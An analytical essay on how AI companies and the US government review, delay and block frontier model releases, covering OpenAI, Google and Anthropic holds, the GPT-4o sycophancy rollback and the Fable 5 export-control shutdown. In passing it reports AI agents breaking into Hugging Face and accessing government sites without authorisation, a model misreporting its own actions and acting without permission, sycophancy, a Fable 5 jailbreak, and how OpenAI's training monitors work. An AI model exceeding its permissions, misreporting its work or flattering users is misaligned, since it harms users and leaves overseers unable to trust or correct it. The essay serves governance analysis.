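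The auditors could still help by giving the board information that hasn't passed through the chief executive. If they report before a release, this may matter most at Anthropic, where the board normally hears about a decision afterwards. OpenAI already has a board committee that can delay releases, so a new committee would add little there unless it had better evidence or more time.

### How a dangerous system could get past the review

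An executive responsible for both the launch and the review has a reason to overrule cautious advice. In the example of 1,000 systems, an executive who overruled advisers and released every flagged system would raise the loss from 298 to 1,000. If the board blocked a random half of those releases, the loss would fall to 649, but the board could do this only if it learned of the disagreements in time.

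Giving the advisers a veto might not help if they had the same incentives as Friedman's official. An executive who can overrule them provides some protection against excessive caution. A better compromise might be to require the executive to tell the board in writing before overruling the advisers, so that someone with less at stake in the launch would know about each disagreement.

The advisers also depend on the staff who prepare their evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The framework guarantees that the Safety Advisory Group receives certain reports, but it sets no minimum staffing or time for preparing them.

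Small product updates can skip the review. OpenAI doesn't ordinarily require extra safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model rated below High, unless it has reason to think the new version is significantly more capable. This is often sensible, but someone has to decide that an update is minor before running the tests that might show otherwise.

A series of minor updates can also add up to a major one. Both companies partly address this by comparing a new system with the last one they assessed, rather than the last one they released. Small improvements should therefore trigger a review eventually, as long as somebody keeps track of the total. New tools and features can also make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself. OpenAI's framework mentions significant new features as a possible trigger for review, but leaves the company to decide which features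 are significant.

The largest gap is the period before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a testing environment, so a gate at public release could not have stopped them. A month later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the internal uses it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools.

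OpenAI responded by monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for good results.) Automated detectors watch the model and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems to investigate. If an alert suggests the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

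Under the new monitoring rule, unresolved doubt is enough to stop the work, whereas at the release gate the chief executive can go ahead despite doubts. A lower bar for stopping makes sense because pausing a training run for a few hours is much less disruptive than cancelling a launch. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

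Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model, trained to work on long tasks, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI had given only a limited number of staff access. It paused their access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before letting some of them back in. The same failures would have been harder to contain if the first users had been the public. Internal use carries risks, but it is a useful stage of a review if the company watches closely and is willing to stop.

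OpenAI now wants formal checks even earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this when the paper was published. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release.

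A well-placed gate doesn't help much if the company hasn't decided what it requires. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and 11 days later it was still planning the update. It paused some training for two weeks and left its largest planned run on hold, but let other work on Astra continue under stricter security.

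OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI therefore had to decide what a Critical model needed when it already had one, and every week of deliberation delayed a finished or nearly finished product. It could have settled much of this a year earlier, when a strict answer would have been less disruptive.

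## What company reviews have stopped, delayed and let through

The public record of these procedures' results is short. It consists of a test that bypassed review, two approvals that staff or users later criticised, and a series of holds in autumn 2026.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that mixed in answers from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such uses first. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied this and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, he conceded that the tests had used early GPT-4 results and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though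 it approved them later.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes an employee stopping one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

Kokotajlo also said that the joint board heard reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop the wider launch. When Microsoft opened the chatbot to more users in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some of them and urged a *Times* journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns.

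The board approved the Indian tests afterwards, so it might well have approved them in advance. The episode is therefore weak evidence that testing was a mistake. It is better evidence that a partner company could skip the review without anyone noticing at the time. A small test is most useful when the reviewers know about it and can require fixes before the next step.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

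OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests under its new Preparedness Framework into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model would pass. An unnamed member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that this was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

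Both accounts can be true, because a team can finish every required test in a week and still have no time to check the results. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the three other categories in its system card, and its framework at the time allowed release at medium or below. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that the first results were based on incomplete data, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, although OpenAI's published rating stayed at medium.

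Nobody has linked GPT-4o to a catastrophe of the kind those tests were for, and the most serious complaints concern other harms. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and cited the compressed testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Another week of testing for biological weapons and hacking risks would not have measured how the model talks to suicidal teenagers.

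Delaying the release by a week would have made users wait that much longer for a better chatbot. OpenAI would also have missed the chance to upstage Google, a loss to the company but not to society. OpenAI did postpone one part of the product, the new voice mode, by a month in June 2024, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content and partly to prepare enough computing capacity for millions of users.

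### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI has documented one false approval in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One user posted a ChatGPT reply that praised them for stopping their medication.

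OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of review the update had gone through. Automated tests measured general behaviour in conversation and skills such as mathematics and coding. Experts talked to the new version to see how it felt to use, and staff ran safety tests for serious harms. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

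The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were mostly worried about its tone and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

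OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. That night OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

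The likely cause of the sycophancy also explains why the A/B test didn't reveal it. Among several changes to training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It thinks this weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so a model that learned to flatter would get more approval from users both in training and in the A/B test.

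A good A/B test result should have made the reviewers slightly more worried about sycophancy. Suppose 95% of sycophantic updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 80% of sound ones. If reviewers start with a 10% estimate that an update is sycophantic, a good result should raise it to about 12%. The only useful evidence came from the testers who felt that something was wrong.

Waiting would also have done little harm, because the old version was still running and users would have missed only the difference between the two. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so each lasted around ten weeks on average. Taking a week to find out what the testers had noticed would have used about a tenth of that time.

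That small benefit is also why this counts as a false approval. The previous version of GPT-4o already did nearly everything people wanted, so even a little harm could make the update worse than no update. Nobody has measured the harm it did in those few days, but OpenAI undid the whole update, including the parts that worked, which is good evidence that the company thought the harm was greater than the benefit.

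OpenAI then changed its review rules so that someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability, made-up facts and a bad personality can block a release. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results are good. It also began building sycophancy tests into its release process and planned an extra stage for volunteers to try new versions early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small changes in future.

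The new rules should catch more bad updates, but they will also delay more good ones, since experts sometimes dislike a change that turns out to be harmless. That is acceptable for a routine update, because people can keep using the existing model while they wait. A delay does more harm when the model under review can do something that no released model can.

### OpenAI's halted rollout

The new rules may have had a real test in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September the company dropped the launch because its researchers had found problems in internal tests, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in *The Wall Street Journal*.

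The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Under OpenAI's framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate.

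After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch. It had also just seen what such behaviour could lead to. A week earlier, Beaumont reports, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

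Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. The decision was a refusal for GPT-6.1 Astra itself, but it was closer to a delay for users, who would get most of the same abilities once OpenAI released a better-behaved successor. In the meantime, they could use other new models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had come out within the previous few days, according to Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

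Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he pointed out that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Without that probability, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this was a false refusal. The comparison with the brakes assumes that refusing was right, but that depends on how often the brakes fail and what the new car can do that the old one can't. The case for the refusal is still fairly strong, because it lost only the model's advantage over its predecessor, and an agent that misreports its own actions makes every other fault harder to detect.

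Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying cause. If OpenAI fixed the problem only that way, it would have accepted the delay and learned little about whether the next model was safe.

### Google's thirteen days

Two days after OpenAI's decision, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, but withheld it from the public. To keep it away from hackers, Google at first gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and the US government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The experts got access through a scheme for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme as a head start against new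 threats.

Google gave no date for a general launch. It said paying developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan would get access next (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Schenck reported that they would get access once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. On 13 October, Google's chief AI architect announced that the model was available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The restriction had lasted thirteen days, as long as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that summer.

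This delay was useful if the head start prevented more harm than everyone else lost by waiting. In thirteen days, defenders can use a new model to find software flaws, but they often can't repair them. Google's own security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Attackers who got Argon in mid-October could therefore have found some of the same flaws still open.

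The head start may have been more useful for Google's safeguards. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) covers outside testing and the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If the defenders who used the model first exposed weaknesses that Google fixed before the general launch, two weeks was a short time to wait for those fixes. If they found nothing, Google at least got some evidence that the model was ready. We can't tell whether the delay was worthwhile without knowing what they found, but it can't have done much harm.

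### Anthropic's three announcements

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several holds in one essay, and the press reported them differently. Johnson wrote that Anthropic had delayed a model's public release by six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also led with the release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) linked the six weeks to training.

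Amodei in fact described three separate decisions, and the six weeks apply only to the last.

| What Anthropic held back | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the filters improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | It wanted to test the model further and strengthen its monitoring and controls | No length given |
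| Pretraining of the next model | It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend.

The paused release is the only one of the three that directly affects customers. It has a specific trigger and a condition for ending, which makes it easier to judge than an open-ended worry. Anthropic could have launched the models with filters that blocked far more requests, as it did with Fable 5's biology filters, but that works only if the filters reliably catch dangerous requests. In early December 2026 it was too soon to tell whether the pause was justified. It will have been useful if better filters let Anthropic release the models with less misuse or less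 over-blocking, but a false refusal if the old filters would have stopped nearly all real attackers.

Limiting internal deployment mostly hurts the developer, whose staff lose the use of their best model. If a model escapes, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A company therefore has a reason to deploy internally too soon, so it is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic waited. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the wait prevented anything without knowing what the extra testing found.

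The delay affected training, not a finished system, so no one can compare the benefits and harms of a particular model. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it.

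Delaying a training run can hurt users more than delaying a launch, because it may push back every later model as well. But a model that doesn't exist yet can't escape or have its weights stolen, so time spent on security before training protects the model from the beginning. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That makes the delay more credible, but also means nobody can yet know its full downside.

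### Are the holds what they seem?

Companies can benefit from announcing that a model is too dangerous to release, because the announcement also advertises the model's power to customers and investors. The timing of the autumn holds adds to the suspicion that publicity was a motive. OpenAI announced its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to address the company's developer conference. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

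The marketing explanation fits some holds better than others. Google's restriction advertised Argon's skill at finding flaws in software, and paying customers were next in line for access. But OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the model it was meant to replace, which seems unlikely to help sell Astra or its successors. Anthropic announced its delays eleven days after a stock market listing that, according to Ortutay, raised $81 billion. That was too late to help sell those shares, but the announcement could still help Anthropic's campaign for laws that would slow its rivals too.

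Others suspect that a safety hold can hide a shortage of computing power. A company that can't serve a new model to millions of people has to delay it anyway, and might prefer to cite safety. Both reasons can apply at once, as OpenAI acknowledged when it postponed GPT-4o's voice mode.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar possibility about Anthropic's training delay. The company might have recently finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computers for the later stages of their training. In that case, it would not have started another pretraining run for several weeks, whatever its safety standards.

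Other commenters replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models to safety work, which would be a lot to give up to support a false story. One argued that an employee would expose a fake pause, and another that Anthropic wouldn't risk its reputation for such a small gain. The argument about employees is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic had used idle weeks for safety work, employees would have no lie to expose. The delay would still have happened, and the security might still have improved.

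An earlier pause at Anthropic is harder to attribute to coincidence, because a chip shortage would not explain why the company took engineers off its products. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Anthropic's description in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

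Records of how a company used its computers before and during a hold could settle the question. METR's team inside Anthropic could have examined them, but Anthropic dropped the planned check of its computing power.

A company's motive doesn't decide whether a hold was right, though. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have done more harm than good, OpenAI was right not to release it, even if it also enjoyed the publicity. Motives matter more for predicting the next decision, because a company that holds models back only when convenient won't do so when a rival is about to launch.

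### The cases that nobody hears about

The way the public learned of each case limits what anyone can conclude from them together.

| Case | What happened | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Bing in India, 2022 | Tested before the board had approved it | A former employee, in 2024 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Approved after a week of tests | Anonymous staff, two months later |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Approved, then withdrawn | Users, within days |
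| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Refused | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Restricted for 13 days | Google |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Three separate holds | Anthropic's chief executive |

The public learned about the approvals because something went wrong or an insider complained. The companies themselves disclosed the holds. A routine approval that works out well isn't news, and a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a model, especially one nobody knew existed.

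Suppose a company reviews 200 systems, approves 185 and refuses or delays 15. An outsider hears about only nine of them, five approvals that went wrong publicly and four refusals or delays that the company announced. The company therefore seems to refuse or delay 44% of what it reviews, when the real figure is 7.5%. Every approval the outsider knows about was a mistake, although at least some of the other 180 were probably fine.

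Public cases such as the sycophancy update can therefore show that a certain kind of mistake is possible, but not how often reviewers make it or whether companies are too strict or too lax overall. Zeff described OpenAI's decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons, but developers may do this more often without disclosing it.

Some models may be withheld without a formal refusal. If a company never schedules a launch, no reviewer has to refuse anything and there is no announcement to count. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models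 to the public and keep them for internal use.

These accounts also have a selection problem. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who think the models are fine. Some of the employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which would lead to false approvals rather than false refusals. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

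When a company keeps a model for internal use instead of releasing it, it gives up the revenue but can still use the model to do research and build its next products. Everyone else gets nothing, so the refusal hurts the company less than it hurts society. The model can also still be dangerous. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and an unreleased model was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

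## When a government holds up a release

In June 2026, the US government twice kept frontier models from most of the people who wanted to use them. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which states that it does not create a mandatory licence for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. By the end of the month, OpenAI had agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved.

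### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order's rules on new models deal only with hacking. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.

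Under the order published in the Federal Register, developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. They can give agencies access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The public could wait much longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release.

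The order also omits much of what a developer would need to plan a launch. It sets out who decides which models are covered, but not what would make a covered model safe enough to release. It includes no deadline for agencies to report their results, no procedure for a model that does badly, and no right of appeal.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later cited the order as barring such requirements, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The text is weaker than that, because it limits only what agencies can do under one section of the order, and a later clause preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

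The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many companies' models on federal computers could attract attackers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

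Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak that got round some of Fable 5's filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

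The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. According to the source, the company was told the reason was a "national security threat" but was given no details.

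A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick to point out that the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

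The government had serious reasons to worry. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If attackers could extend Amazon's method, they might get the model's full abilities.

Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic's judgement. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

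White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws.

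Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and three less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single attack demonstrated in Amazon's report could reproduce it, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending their own software would ask.

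Those comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same method. Officials needed time to find that out. Suppose users lose 1 unit of benefit each day the model is offline, and attackers do 50 units of harm each day they can use the full model. Officials should then take the model offline if they think there is more than a 2% chance that the method gives attackers the full model. On 12 June, a day after hearing about the jailbreak, they could reasonably have put the chance above 2%.

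But officials should have repeated that calculation as test results came in, and a shutdown of nearly three weeks is harder to defend. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, came to agree that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Their tests may have revealed problems that neither side has described in public.

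On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's method. The company had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These promises may be useful, but they go well beyond the flaw that prompted the ban, and a government that can keep a product off the market can use the delay to bargain for such promises.

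Anthropic did not estimate how much customers lost from the shutdown in either of its two statements. Its other models stayed online, so most users lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model for 19 days. If a model is useful for about 200 days, they lost nearly a tenth of that advantage.

The vetted defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks and, by Anthropic's account, had no equally good substitute. The jailbreak was a poor reason to cut them off, because Anthropic had already given them a version with fewer safeguards. The government's concerns about the telecommunications company were a better reason to check the list of users, but they didn't justify cutting off every American organisation on it. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its other partners at home and abroad.

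### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI sent officials the names of potential customers and got feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). About 20 partners had access, each approved individually, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026).

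The government was worried about the model's general ability to hack, not a particular flaw in its safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios mentions these tests and meetings but no change to the model or its safeguards before the launch on 9 July.

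The government's request may not account for all 13 days. OpenAI cited its uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release, and Roytburg and Nolan report that the company planned two more weeks of tests by human experts before the launch. OpenAI still objected to making government approval of customers standard practice.

A White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary, though it had just seen the government shut down a rival's best models.

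A company that cared only about lost days would accept a 13-day wait to avoid a 19-day shutdown only if it thought the shutdown was at least 68% likely. But a shutdown can also drive away customers and damage relations with the government, so a much smaller chance of one could be enough to make the company cooperate.

### How good the two decisions were

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
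| **Stated concern** | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | The model's general hacking ability |
| **Evidence** | Amazon's report, then government tests | OpenAI's own tests, then government tests |
| **Who lost access** | Everyone | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| **How long** | 19 days for Fable 5, and 14 days or more for Mythos 5 | 13 days |
| **What changed first** | A new filter and several promises to the government | More tests and meetings |

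The government handled GPT-5.6 better than it handled Anthropic's case. It acted before the launch, when nobody yet depended on the model, and OpenAI could answer questions while some customers were already using it. Anthropic had to respond within hours to a concern that it says nobody had explained in detail.

Anthropic also says it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If so, the approval lasted three days. New evidence can justify a reversal, but developers will have less reason to seek approval if one call from a competitor can undo it.

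The Commerce Department didn't have to consult other departments before sending the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as a licence, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risks. Skipping the consultation saved time in what officials saw as an emergency, but it also removed a chance to ask whether the ban had to include Mythos 5.

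On 18 June, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the conditions for lifting the ban and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had judged other developers' models by the same standard. An administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. A developer can't plan around that rule without knowing how the government measures a model's level.

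The legal basis was also in doubt. Export controls normally apply when someone sends a product or technical information abroad or reveals it to a foreigner, but people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

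Foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this possibility doesn't make access an export, because the rules don't treat a merely theoretical chance of obtaining technology as one.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown considers that breadth unprecedented, but thinks the models' known hacking abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

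Nobody can list every possible emergency in advance, so some unpredictability was unavoidable. But the government could have decided beforehand who may order a shutdown, how soon the developer sees the evidence, and when the order expires unless renewed.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that a month later it remained unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

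Critics had described the events of June in similar terms. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, objected that this informal system had no consistent rules.

Critics argue that a voluntary review becomes a licence if companies expect punishment for avoiding it. Their best evidence is Kessler's statement to the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.

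Still, the system differs from a licence. A developer can legally launch without asking, and a government that wants to stop the launch has to act and risk losing in court. Under a licence, an agency can stop a launch by doing nothing. A developer with good lawyers and strong evidence may prefer the informal system, but a small company that can't afford a legal fight with the government might be safer with a written rule and a right of appeal.

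The secrecy is partly justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers would learn what it considers dangerous. But it could publish deadlines, procedures and the names of the officials who decide without revealing the tests.

The September accord between the White House and six AI companies doesn't fill this gap, since it concerns companies' own controls and audits.

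### Who tests for the government

It is hard to know how independent CAISI's findings are, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary imposed the ban on Anthropic and then decided when to lift it. Its researchers might hesitate to report that their boss's ban was unnecessary. If Anthropic's account is accurate, they praised the safeguards that had prompted the ban, which suggests some independence. But the public learned this from Anthropic, not from a report by the centre.

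The centre may also become dependent on the companies it tests. After the ban, Anthropic promised to give government researchers a significant amount of computing power and to have its staff work alongside them. That should improve the tests, but it could also make the centre reluctant to upset the company.

Earlier agreements gave the centre's parent agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't require the agency to tell the public about its tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

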